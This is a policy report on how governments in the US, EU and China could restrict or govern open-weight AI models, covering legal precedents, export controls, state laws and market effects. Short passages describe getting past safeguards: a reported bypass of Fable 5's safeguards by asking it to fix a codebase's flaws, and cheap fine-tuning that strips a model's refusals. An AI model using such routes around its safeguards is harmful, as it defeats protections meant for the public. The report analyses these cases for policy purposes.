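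A delay also keeps a useful model away from small security teams, researchers and businesses, some of whom would have used it to find flaws themselves. The delay is worthwhile only if the harm it prevents exceeds what they lose. Nobody has published estimates of both the harm prevented and the loss for Mythos Preview.

Z.ai spent most of the five months before GLM-5.3 catching up, and that time would have passed without any rule about publishing weights. Its evaluation with security partners added only two weeks, about a tenth of the total. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro as a hosted service for twelve days before the date it had promised to release the weights (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). A government considering a mandatory delay should therefore ask what defenders could do with the weeks or months the rule would add. Two more weeks might be enough for Firefox to ship an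 update but would make almost no difference to a programme for stockpiling respirators.

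## What United States law can restrict

A government that wants to delay or block open weights needs legal power over somebody who handles them. The powers the US government might use come mostly from laws that Congress passed for other purposes, such as keeping weapons technology from rivals or cutting off payments to foreign enemies. These powers are most effective against an American developer that has not yet published its model. They are less effective against models from abroad, which now include many of the strongest open-weight models, and least effective against people who already have a copy.

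### Whether weights count as speech

The First Amendment forbids Congress from making laws "abridging the freedom of speech". Courts are especially hostile to prior restraint, stopping a publication in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. If weights are speech, requiring developers to get a licence before publishing them would be a prior restraint. Whether weights are speech is unsettled, so lawyers argue from three older cases about computer code.

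In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish it. Officials told him that the program was a munition and that he needed one. In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled in his favour by two votes to one. It held that source code, the text of a program as people write it, is speech when cryptographers use it to express ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. It also objected that officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export might harm national security or foreign policy, that no time limit applied once they had referred an application to the President, and that no court could review a refusal.

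The judges gave no opinion on object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs. Their ruling also has no legal force today, because the Ninth Circuit withdrew it to rehear the case before more judges, and the government settled before the rehearing. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein recounts this history in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024). Other courts have still used the ruling's reasoning.

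Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption programs on his website. The government let him export a printed textbook chapter containing such code, but not the electronic version. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit also found that source code is protected speech. But it said that judges weighing a restriction should consider what the code can do, and that national security can outweigh the interest in publishing. It sent the case back to a lower court because the government had since amended the rules.

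The case that helps regulators most is *Universal v. Corley*, which the Second Circuit decided in 2001. Film studios had won an order that stopped a website from posting or knowingly linking to DeCSS, a program that unlocked the copy protection on DVDs. A federal statute bans the distribution of such tools. The judges accepted that the program was speech but upheld the order, because the ban was aimed at what the program did to a DVD and not at any idea a reader might learn from it. A restriction of that kind must serve a substantial government interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. DeCSS was already all over the internet by then, so under this precedent a ban can be constitutional even when existing copies make it less useful.

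Rozenshtein argues that weights are further from speech than any of these programs. Even a skilled engineer cannot read a meaning in billions of numbers, and people share weights to make machines do things, not to tell each other something. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, reach the same conclusion. They compare weights to object code, though they think the First Amendment probably does protect the algorithms used to train a model, which people write and discuss. (Scher is also an author of the draft treaty to cap training.)

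Some groups disagree. *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, part of a 2024 report by NTIA, a Commerce Department agency, quotes the Abundance Institute, a think tank that accepts the comparison with object code and concludes that people who publish weights have a protected interest in doing so. *Corley* gives this view some support. The judges wrote that experienced programmers can and do read object code, and that how easily people can understand a work is irrelevant. Researchers also learn a good deal by analysing weights. Rozenshtein, drawing on the legal scholar Orin Kerr, answers that anything conveys information about itself. You can learn how a padlock works by taking it apart, but this does not make selling padlocks a form of speech.

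Weights probably get less protection than source code, but the way a rule is written may matter more than how much protection weights get. A rule against publishing models that can write working exploits targets what a model does, so it might pass the test in *Corley* even if weights are speech. If a rule instead targeted what models express, such as denial of the Tiananmen Square massacre, the government would need a compelling interest and the least restrictive means of serving it. Mark and Scher point out that the First Amendment protects even propaganda. The proposed testing of Chinese models for ideological alignment is therefore a poor basis for a ban, although it might work as a condition for selling to the government.

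A licensing scheme would also be legally safer if it avoided the faults in *Bernstein* by having clear criteria, a short deadline and a right of appeal to a court. Mark and Scher think such a scheme would probably survive a challenge, but that Congress would have to pass a new law to create it, because courts do not let agencies decide a question this large without clear authority. They worry more about speed, since agencies often take much longer to write a rule than developers take to release a new model.

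### Export controls and published weights

The Commerce Department controls exports of technology that has both civilian and military uses. Under its rules, giving controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's home country. But as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains, the rules exclude technology and software that has been widely disseminated. Weights that anyone can download fit that description.

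The Biden administration kept this exclusion when it wrote the first export rule on weights in January 2025. The rule covered only the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. It also exempted any closed model less capable than the best open one, so each strong open release would have reduced the number of controlled models. The Commerce Department reasoned that the benefits of letting developers publish weights currently outweighed the risks. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, before it had restricted any weights in practice.

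### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

A year later the same administration went further than the Biden rule would have. The Commerce Department's order of 12 June 2026 covered foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

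Commerce acted through an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence. Such letters take effect at once, without the public consultation that a new rule requires. Officials had used them before to block sales of advanced chips to China. Oddly, Commerce cited a regulation about military-intelligence users in a few countries, including China and Russia, but applied the order to people from every country. It also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology.

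The two sides disagree about why the order was needed. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports David Sacks's claim that a trusted partner of both the company and the government, reportedly Amazon, had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Sacks said the bypass resulted in the "operability of a cyber weapon", and that officials sent the letter only after Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it understood the technique to be asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It said the demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Anthropic also said the government had given it only verbal evidence.

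It is doubtful that using a hosted model counts as an export. The weights never left Anthropic's servers. Harvard Law Review notes that the Commerce Department has treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules, and that the department explained in 2016 that potential access to technology does not by itself count as a release. The government could reply that customers can distil a model from its answers. But the deemed-export rule leaves out object code, even though people can sometimes reconstruct source code from it, so the possibility of extraction has not been enough to trigger the rule in the past.

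Rozenshtein sees a better argument for controlling particular answers. If a model gave instructions for building a cyberattack tool that is under export control, those instructions might count as controlled technology. This could justify blocking some answers, but it would justify a complete ban only if Anthropic's filters could not block those answers. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which Rozenshtein takes as a sign that existing law does not clearly cover such access.

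The government soon eased the order. Legion Legaltech, a company, sued the government on 23 June. By 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for a list of trusted American companies and agencies, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign staff (letter quoted in Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). Fable was available again by July, when Hugging Face's team sent it material from the intrusion they were investigating.

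Commerce might send a similar letter to an American developer that was about to publish a model's weights. The law would fit this case better in one respect, because Rozenshtein considers the weights "the actual technology item itself". But the developer could argue that publishing the weights excludes them from the export rules, so Commerce would probably have to change that exclusion first.

The government did this in the 1990s, when it denied encryption software the usual exemption for publicly available programs and defined posting it on the internet as an export. The Ninth Circuit struck down those rules in *Bernstein*. If a court decided that weights are speech, a private letter with no published criteria and no deadline would be open to much the same objections. Such a letter would also not affect Kimi K3, because Moonshot does not need an American licence to publish its own model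 in China.

### Powers over models that come from abroad

Export controls apply to what leaves the United States, not to Chinese open-weight models entering it. The government could try several other powers, which differ mainly in whether they restrict the developer, the American companies that offer its models, or the people who use them.

| Power | What it can restrict | What it leaves alone | Use on AI models |
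| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Entity List | Exports to a listed company | Downloads of the company's published models | Zhipu is listed |
| Sanctions | Payments to a company and contracts with it | Possibly free downloads | Threatened in July 2026 |
| Supply-chain rules | Hosting or selling Chinese models in the United States | Copies people already have | Draft rules dropped in 2025 |
| Federal purchasing rules | Use by agencies and their contractors | Everyone else | Used against Anthropic |
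| Liability for hosts | Hosting by companies that cannot bear the risk | People who run a model themselves | Considered and dropped in 2025 |

The Entity List restricts what people may send to a listed company. An American needs a licence to ship chips or controlled technical data to one, but downloading a published file from Hugging Face is not an export. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* therefore gets the direction wrong when it reports that putting Chinese AI companies on the list "would effectively cut off U.S. access without a license".

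Zhipu (Z.ai) is already on the list, yet Hugging Face used its GLM-5.2 model in July 2026, and Just Security reports that the American coding platforms Cursor and Windsurf have built Zhipu's models into their products.

Listing a company can still discourage customers. A business that uses Zhipu's hosted service sends it prompts, and sending proprietary code or technical data in them could count as an export to a listed company. Running the downloaded weights on American servers avoids that problem. Cautious lawyers may also advise against using anything from a listed company, even where the rules allow it. But listing mainly affects the company's supplies. Putting Moonshot on the list would make it harder for the company to buy chips for its next model, but Kimi K3 would remain available.

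**Sanctions.** The International Emergency Economic Powers Act allows the Treasury to forbid Americans to deal with a foreign company. Sanctions would have more commercial effect on Moonshot than a listing would. They could prevent large cloud companies from making the separate agreement that Kimi K3's licence requires of them, but a researcher who downloads the weights for free doesn't need that agreement.

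The researcher might also have a legal defence. To protect the free flow of information, Congress has amended the act so that the President cannot use it to restrict "informational materials". It is unclear whether weights qualify. Legion Legaltech argued in its June lawsuit that Fable and its outputs do, and Harvard Law Review describes that position as arguable. As in the dispute about speech, the answer depends on whether a weights file is mainly information or mainly a tool. Hosted services are easier to restrict, and the Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services.

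**Supply-chain rules.** The closest fit is a Commerce Department programme that can ban foreign technology from American information and communications systems. Just Security describes two precedents. In June 2024 Commerce banned the products of the Russian antivirus maker Kaspersky, because Russian law could compel the company to help the intelligence services and its software had privileged access to customers' computers. In January 2025 Commerce banned connected-vehicle technology from companies under Chinese or Russian jurisdiction. A similar ban, on one company or a whole category of technology, could stop American cloud companies from hosting Chinese models or sending customers' requests to servers in China.

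The comparison with Kaspersky works well for a Chinese company's hosted service, which receives its customers' data. It works less well for weights that run on an American server, because the developer has no connection to them. The government would have to argue, with test results to support it, that the file itself is dangerous, for example because the model writes insecure code or contains a hidden backdoor. It would also have to decide whether the ban covers an American company's fine-tuned version of a Chinese model. The programme rests on the same emergency powers as sanctions, so someone could also raise the exemption for informational materials.

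**Purchasing rules.** The government has the most freedom when it decides what to buy. It can refuse to use a model, and require its contractors to do the same, without banning anyone else from using it. Voluntary standards sometimes become contract requirements. Just Security gives the example of federal guidance on protecting sensitive but unclassified information, which defence contractors must now follow.

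A purchasing rule can affect companies that never sell to the government directly, because a start-up's code may end up in a defence contractor's product. The government can also easily misuse this power. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic, an American company, as a "supply chain risk". Rozenshtein considers the government's legal case for this dubious, and Anthropic was still challenging the decision in court in June.

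**Liability.** In 2025 the White House considered an order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach. No company could honestly guarantee the security of any large model, so a careful host would probably have treated the order as a ban. A small host with few assets might have accepted the liability. Microsoft already leaves the risk with its customers. It states in its documentation that it has not evaluated models it doesn't sell directly, including the Chinese open-weight models on its platform.

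One advantage of liability over a ban is that the government does not have to decide which models are safe. A rule requiring reasonable care would keep much of this advantage and let more companies comply.

### How the 2026 dispute developed

Officials had tried to restrict Chinese open-weight models before Kimi K3 appeared. In 2025 they considered the Entity List, supply-chain rules, the liability order, and a security advisory that would have discouraged American companies from using the models. According to Axios, colleagues who did not want to stifle innovation blocked all four. Some of those colleagues later left the government, including the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan.

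Within about a week of Kimi K3's launch in July 2026, Axios reported that the efforts had revived. The White House accused Moonshot of distilling Fable, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" for Chinese companies whose covert distillation amounted to theft. Axios saw the focus on copying as a way to act against Chinese companies without broadly restricting open models. That focus would also limit the government, which would have no basis for imposing these penalties on a Chinese developer that trained a dangerous model without covert distillation.

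The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* summarises New York Times reporting based on officials and people in the industry. White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, Bessent and Lutnick spent weeks debating options that included sanctions, a trade blacklist, and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers. OpenAI and Anthropic pushed for restrictions on their Chinese rivals, the newspaper reported, although Dario Amodei says Anthropic has never advocated a ban on open-weight models. Executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta lobbied privately against restrictions, while the industry letter of 24 July made the case publicly.

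The administration backed off, at least for now, and turned to making American models more competitive. People in the industry did not expect tough measures before Xi Jinping's visit in September. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce official, called the dispute a "cage fight" that was mostly about money and market power. As far as the reporting shows, lobbying and diplomacy stopped the restrictions before anyone tested their legality in court.

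In August the administration finished its voluntary framework for reviewing closed models before release. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* reports that the framework explicitly does not restrict open models after release, and that the White House did not plan to publish it. A voluntary framework would have done little to restrict Chinese models anyway. As Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios, it "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3". Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on AI, thought leaving out open models might even help Chinese developers.

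Congress took a similarly mild approach in September, when it advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Publicising risks leaves users free to choose, so it raises few of the legal problems that a ban would.

The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), written with the Homeland Security Committee, followed on 20 November. The committees began in April by writing to companies including Anysphere, which makes Cursor, and examined where American companies get Chinese models and how widely they use them. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) reports that the two Republican chairmen recommend keeping the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure,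 and building up American alternatives. If the government followed this advice, a defence contractor would have to stop using Kimi K3, but a video-game studio could keep using it.

### State laws on frontier developers

While the federal government argued about Chinese models, three states passed laws on how the largest developers manage risk. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. The three laws set disclosure and reporting requirements but do not stop developers from publishing weights.

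The heaviest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. California and New York require these companies to publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and reduce serious risks. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, where the penalty for a first violation can reach $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

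California's law does not exempt open-weight developers. It requires large developers to describe how they secure unreleased weights, which implies that releasing weights on purpose is not a security failure. A company like Meta therefore has much the same paperwork whether it publishes a model or keeps it closed.

These laws barely affect small developers. California's applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, about sixty times what Ai2 used for Olmo 3 32B. A company that crosses this threshold but earns less than $500 million must publish basic information about its model and report incidents, but does not need a safety framework. Someone who fine-tunes a downloaded model on a few rented chips is far below both limits.

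The exemptions make sense for hobbyists and universities, but they also free a low-revenue company from the most demanding duties, even if it publishes a very capable model. A state could also have trouble collecting a fine from a developer in Beijing. The duty to report incidents is less effective for open weights, even when the developer is large and American, because the developer has no records of how people use downloaded copies.

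## Rules in Europe and China, and the limits of national control

The European Union regulates large AI models more closely than any American state does, and its rules also apply to foreign developers. But most of the strongest open-weight models come from China, where European officials cannot search an office or collect a fine. Chinese officials can do both, and in October 2026 they proposed export controls that would give them notice before a company publishes a powerful model.

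### What the EU's AI Act requires of an open model

The AI Act, in force since August 2024, does not forbid publishing weights, but it puts duties on the provider of a general-purpose model, normally the company that trained it. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a model generally counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can generate text, speech, images or video. A hobbyist's 7-billion-parameter model trained with 5.9 × 10²¹ FLOP falls below that threshold. People who run a downloaded model at home for private purposes also have no duties under the Act.

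| Duty | Closed, up to 10²⁵ FLOP | Open source, up to 10²⁵ FLOP | Any model above 10²⁵ FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Keep technical documentation for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give information to companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
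| Test for serious risks, reduce them, report incidents and secure the model | No | No | Yes |

A developer gets the relief in the middle column only if it publishes the weights and basic information about the model's design, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model. The training data can stay private. What the G7 calls "Open Weights AI" can therefore qualify, unlike "Weights Available AI". Kimi K3 probably doesn't qualify, because Moonshot requires some large companies to make a separate agreement before using it commercially.

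The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk", and the relief no longer applies to it. Llama 3.1 405B is over this line, while gpt-oss-120b and Olmo 3 32B are under it. A provider can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a smaller model that it considers just as capable. Ending the relief here seems sensible, because publishing a model makes some paperwork unnecessary by letting outsiders examine it, but does not make a dangerous model safer.

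The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. Officials may therefore hear about a model while it is still in training, but the provider does not need their approval to publish it.

Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who fine-tunes a model also becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third would be about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly 500,000 times what it takes to fine-tune the model on ten million tokens. Someone who removed the model's refusals by fine-tuning it on that many tokens would therefore have no duties as its provider. Much bigger changes could also fall below the threshold. One estimate is that DeepSeek used 20% of R1's total compute after pretraining, which is a quarter of what the earlier stages took. If so, another company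 could have turned the same base model into R1 without becoming its provider.

The one-third rule spares thousands of small developers pointless paperwork, and a regulator could not supervise them all anyway. But it means the Act controls the original release and very little of what people do with the model later.

### What the Commission can do now

The Commission has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test models itself, and require a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the European market. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025, such as Llama 3.1 405B, have until August 2027 to comply.

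The EU amended the Act on 8 July 2026, mainly to give companies more time to comply with the rules on "high-risk" uses of AI, in areas such as hiring and policing. Those rules now start in December 2027 or August 2028. The amendment did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models.

It also added a ban to the Act, in force since 2 December 2026, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people who have not consented. Open-source systems, including image models, get no exemption, so the European developer of an "undressing" tool can no longer use its free release as a defence.

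If the Commission ordered a developer to withdraw an open-weight model, hosting sites and cloud companies in Europe would probably stop offering it, but existing copies would remain.

### Developers with no office in the Union

A foreign developer whose model was trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP must appoint a representative in the EU, who keeps the model's documentation and answers the Commission's questions. Moonshot probably needs one, since a model as good as Kimi K3 is unlikely to have taken less compute. But if Moonshot refused to appoint a representative or ignored a fine, the Commission would have to find company money or other assets within its reach to enforce the rules.

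The European Commission has some leverage over a company that sells a hosted service, because the company would not want to lose its paying European customers. A developer that only gives away weights has much less to lose, so the Commission would have to rely on intermediaries such as Hugging Face, which has an office in Paris, and on European businesses that use the model.

The guidelines already shift responsibility to European companies in one case. If a developer clearly excludes the EU from where its model may be used, a European company that builds the model into a product anyway becomes the provider. Officials can reach that company, but it did not train the model and may lack the information to document it properly.

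Beijing might also tell Chinese developers not to cooperate. On 19 August 2026, China's justice ministry ruled on an EU foreign-subsidy investigation of the online retailer JD.com. It found that the EU's methods of investigating Chinese entities across borders were improper extraterritorial jurisdiction, according to 深圳市商务发展促进中心's *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026), a trade-law bulletin from Shenzhen. The case did not involve AI, but the ministry could object in the same way if the Commission demanded Moonshot's training records.

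### The talks of July 2026

China's government has been undecided about open weights. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times based on three unnamed sources, describes meetings that the commerce ministry held in June and early July with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. Officials discussed limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, both closed and open, although the limits might apply only to future models. They also discussed treating leaks of AI technology as national security offences. Two of the sources said officials were deeply worried that the United States might use Anthropic's Mythos against China.

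The report also describes a more specific plan from a round table of Chinese legal experts in May. Developers of basic open-source tools would only have to file a notice, and more advanced technology would need a security review. The most sensitive frontier models would stay private or be available only within China. The experts had no power to adopt the plan, which is close to what some Western advocates of targeted controls want.

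On 17 July, President Xi Jinping called for openness and open source in a speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights ten days later. According to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, leaders of Chinese AI laboratories reported no government pressure to close their models. But Xi also called for AI to remain secure and controllable. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) interprets the speech as a sign that Beijing had not yet decided how to balance the two aims.

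### The proposal of 16 October

China's commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies to the country's export control list, 23 of them in AI (商务部, 2026). The draft would ban the export of some, including models trained on what Chinese law calls "core data" and AI that generates and mutates malicious code. It would require a licence to export others, including AI that helps find software vulnerabilities.

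A large model would need a licence if it used at least 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute, had at least two trillion parameters, or ranked among the ten most capable models in the world. *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026) applies these criteria to current models. Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all exceed two trillion parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has only 1.6 trillion parameters but ranks in the top ten.

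The ranking is the most interesting of the three conditions because, unlike a fixed compute threshold, a top-ten rule would cover a small distilled model and would never need updating. But companies cannot be sure in advance where a new model will rank or which ranking officials will use.

China treats a restricted model differently depending on how it leaves the country. The table is based on the ministry's answers to questions about the draft, in 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026).

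| What the developer does | Treatment under the draft |
| --- | --- |
| Offers the model through an API, app or website | Not covered |
| Puts a lightweight version on users' devices | Not covered |
| Has already published the model | Not covered |
| Publishes a new model as open source | Automatic licence |
| Runs the model on its own cloud servers abroad | Automatic licence available |
| Installs the model on other servers abroad | Licence needed |

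The ministry reasons that an export happens when restricted technology moves from China to another country. When a customer abroad uses an API, they receive the model's answers, but the weights stay in China. The American order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was based on the opposite view, that letting foreigners use a hosted model was an export.

The draft would grant open-source releases an automatic licence, through a process the ministry describes as close to instant. Developers would still have to apply, so officials would know about a release before it happened, and they could change the rule later without having to build a new system. The draft's effect on open weights also depends heavily on how officials interpret its ban on technology for generating malicious code. A ban covering only tools built for that purpose would hardly affect general models, but one covering any model that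 can write a working attack would have prevented Z.ai from publishing GLM-5.3.

### Registration, and what has happened since

The announcement's registration requirement took effect immediately. Until the final list is in force, companies must register before they export any of the 40 technologies. This applies if they transfer ownership abroad, license the technology for use abroad, or come under foreign control, and the ministry can add other cases. The form asks for the recipient, the destination, the purpose and the expected price. These questions suit a sale to one customer much better than the release of a file that anyone in the world can download for free.

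DeepSeek and MiniMax registered within a week, then published models and licensed them abroad, according to 玉渊谭天's *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*. 玉渊谭天, an account affiliated with the state broadcaster, published the article to reassure people that China was not closing its AI industry, so it had good reason to choose cases that went smoothly. The article also quotes lawyers who took part in discussions of the draft and now want clearer instructions on how companies should comply.

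Moonshot provided a better test on 4 November, when it published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Kimi, Moonshot's product site, describes the model as "3T-class", or about three trillion parameters, well above the proposed limit. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported that the weights were on Hugging Face for anyone to deploy. The interim rules did not stop the release of the strongest open-weight model so far. The public consultation closed on 15 November, and final rules do not seem to have followed by early December.

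### Who controls the next release

A model is easiest to stop before its first release, so the Chinese government has far more influence over unreleased Chinese models than the US government or the EU can have over those already released.

Beijing does not need an export law to stop Chinese companies from releasing weights. Webster writes that the government can certainly do so, "whether through legal or other means". A Chinese laboratory that wanted to publish a model against Beijing's wishes could not count on escaping this power by moving abroad. The start-up Manus moved its headquarters and core staff from China to Singapore in 2025, and Meta agreed to buy it that December for at least $2 billion. Chinese authorities still prohibited the deal in April 2026, and in August Manus announced that it was independent again.

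Webster infers from the continued releases that officials did not consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. He doubts that fear of dissidents would change their minds, because China monitors its internet closely and large models need expensive hardware. He thinks they would more plausibly act over cyberattacks on Chinese interests, but in August the top Chinese models were still well behind American ones at hacking. That has since changed. In December, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro, released a month earlier, was comparable to Mythos 5. The release is therefore weak evidence of what officials in Beijing would have done had they known.

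The effect of Chinese restrictions on the rest of the world depends on who else can publish a strong model. By Raschka's estimates, Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, is 84 days further behind the closed frontier than Kimi K3.1 Pro. China acting alone could therefore set open models back by about three months, as long as American companies kept publishing theirs. The United States acting alone would not set back the best open model, because it is Chinese.

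If both countries stopped, the delay would probably be much longer. Mistral in France and developers in South Korea and the United Arab Emirates also publish weights, but none is known for models this close to the frontier. Scher and colleagues guess that a joint pause in training would gain perhaps a couple of years before someone else caught up. The main obstacle for a third country might be chips rather than money, since Z.ai spent only $216 million on research compute in a year. Asia Society reports that even Chinese laboratories still train their frontier models largely on foreign hardware, which they use through partners abroad. The countries that host those data centres therefore also have some influence over the next Chinese release.

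If China stopped releasing models, a company in another country could also take weights that are already public and add reinforcement learning, as Z.ai did with an existing base model to make GLM-5.3. This would require skill and a lot of compute, but not a new base model or Beijing's permission. The better the last published model is, the less China would achieve by stopping future releases.

### What a joint rule would need

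AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the American and Chinese governments have agreed to keep humans in control of decisions about nuclear weapons, and that in September they set up a dialogue and a channel for communicating about incidents involving advanced AI. Neither commitment covers the publication of weights. But if American testers found a dangerous ability in a Chinese model while it was available only as a hosted service, they could use the channel to warn Beijing before the weights were released.

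A rule on publishing models would be easier to agree on than a cap on training in two respects. Each government could keep its own most powerful models, so neither would have to trust the other with its security. Nobody would need to inspect data centres, because a published model is visible to everyone. The main way to cheat would be to let a model "leak", as LLaMA did, and deny responsibility.

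The two sides would first have to agree on which models to hold back. China's draft and California's law both use a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, which is a convenient starting point for deciding which models to test. Deciding which ones to block would require common tests for abilities such as writing exploits or helping to make a virus, because a model can be near the frontier in general ability and far behind it in hacking, as Kimi K3 was. In explaining its draft, the ministry described the spread of malicious-code technology to "non-state actors" as a danger to everyone, so there may be some common ground on cyberattacks.

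Both governments would also need more time for testing than the eleven or twelve days that Moonshot has left between offering a model as a service and publishing its weights. A fixed waiting period of a few months would let them test a model through its API. Each could then check the other's results, which matters because either might be tempted to fail a rival's product.

The United States might find it harder than China to keep such a promise, because the US government's legal power to block an American release is uncertain. China could withhold the automatic licence, but it would be giving up more than the United States. Chinese companies have too few chips to serve the whole world from their own servers, and Webster notes that publishing weights brings them users, investors and talent. China would probably want something in return, such as more chips.

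## Open weights and the market power of large providers

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google charge for access to models that nobody else can offer without their permission. When a developer publishes a model's weights, any company with enough chips can sell access to the model, and customers can switch hosts if they dislike the price. A rule that keeps weights private could therefore raise prices as well as reduce misuse, and some of the companies that would gain are advising governments on the rules.

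### How published weights lower prices

The developer of a closed model decides who may sell it. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, studied OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives software developers access to hundreds of models through one account. Only OpenAI and Microsoft sold GPT-5 there. Anthropic, Amazon and Google all sold Claude Sonnet 4, but at the same price. DeepSeek-V3, which has open weights, had 16 competing hosts.

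Those hosts did not pay to train DeepSeek-V3, so they only need to recover the cost of running it. If one charges much more than that, another can undercut it. Open models also limit what the seller of a closed model can charge:

$$\text{price}_{\text{closed}} \le \text{price}_{\text{open}} + v + s$$

Here *v* is what the closed model's extra quality is worth to the customer, and *s* is the cost of switching. For routine work, *v* may be close to zero, but open models hardly limit the price for work that only the closed model can do.

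Suppose an online shop uses a model to write 100,000 customer replies a day, at 200 tokens each, and every model in the table writes acceptable replies. Fortune (2026) gives the July 2026 prices for all the models except Opus 5. The Opus 5 price is an estimate based on *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026), which reports that Opus 5 costs about half as much per token as Fable 5.

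| Model | Weights | Price per million output tokens | Cost per day | Cost per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fable 5 | Closed | $50 | $1,000 | $365,000 |
| Opus 5 | Closed | about $25 | $500 | $183,000 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | $15 | $300 | $110,000 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | $4.40 | $88 | $32,000 |
| DeepSeek V4 | Open | $0.87 | $17 | $6,400 |

These costs exclude the input, meaning the customers' messages and the shop's instructions. The comparison also slightly favors the open models, because few shops would use Fable 5 for this and closed providers have cheap models too. By Kitson's figures for September, OpenAI's small Luna and Nano models cost less than an eighteenth as much per token as its two leading models.

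Nagle and Yue found that OpenRouter customers paid an average of $1.86 per million tokens for closed models and $0.23 for open ones in the summer of 2025. They attribute most of the difference to competition between hosts. Their direct evidence for this is fairly weak, since the number of hosts explains only about 5% of the variation in the logarithm of open models' prices. Open models may also be cheaper because many are smaller.

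Hosts of the same model compete on more than price. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found that their list prices were fairly similar, while their speed and error handling varied a lot. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) found that answer quality differed too. A customer who picks the cheapest host may get worse service.

Some evidence suggests that open models make closed ones cheaper. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports that closed providers cut their prices after each major open release, though they might have planned some of those cuts anyway. It also measures market concentration by adding up the squares of each company's percentage share, which gives 10,000 for a monopoly. The total fell from 4,558 to 2,086, roughly equivalent to going from two equal-sized companies to five. The paper concludes that the market is correcting itself, but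 the total is still above 1,800, the level above which American competition authorities class a market as highly concentrated.

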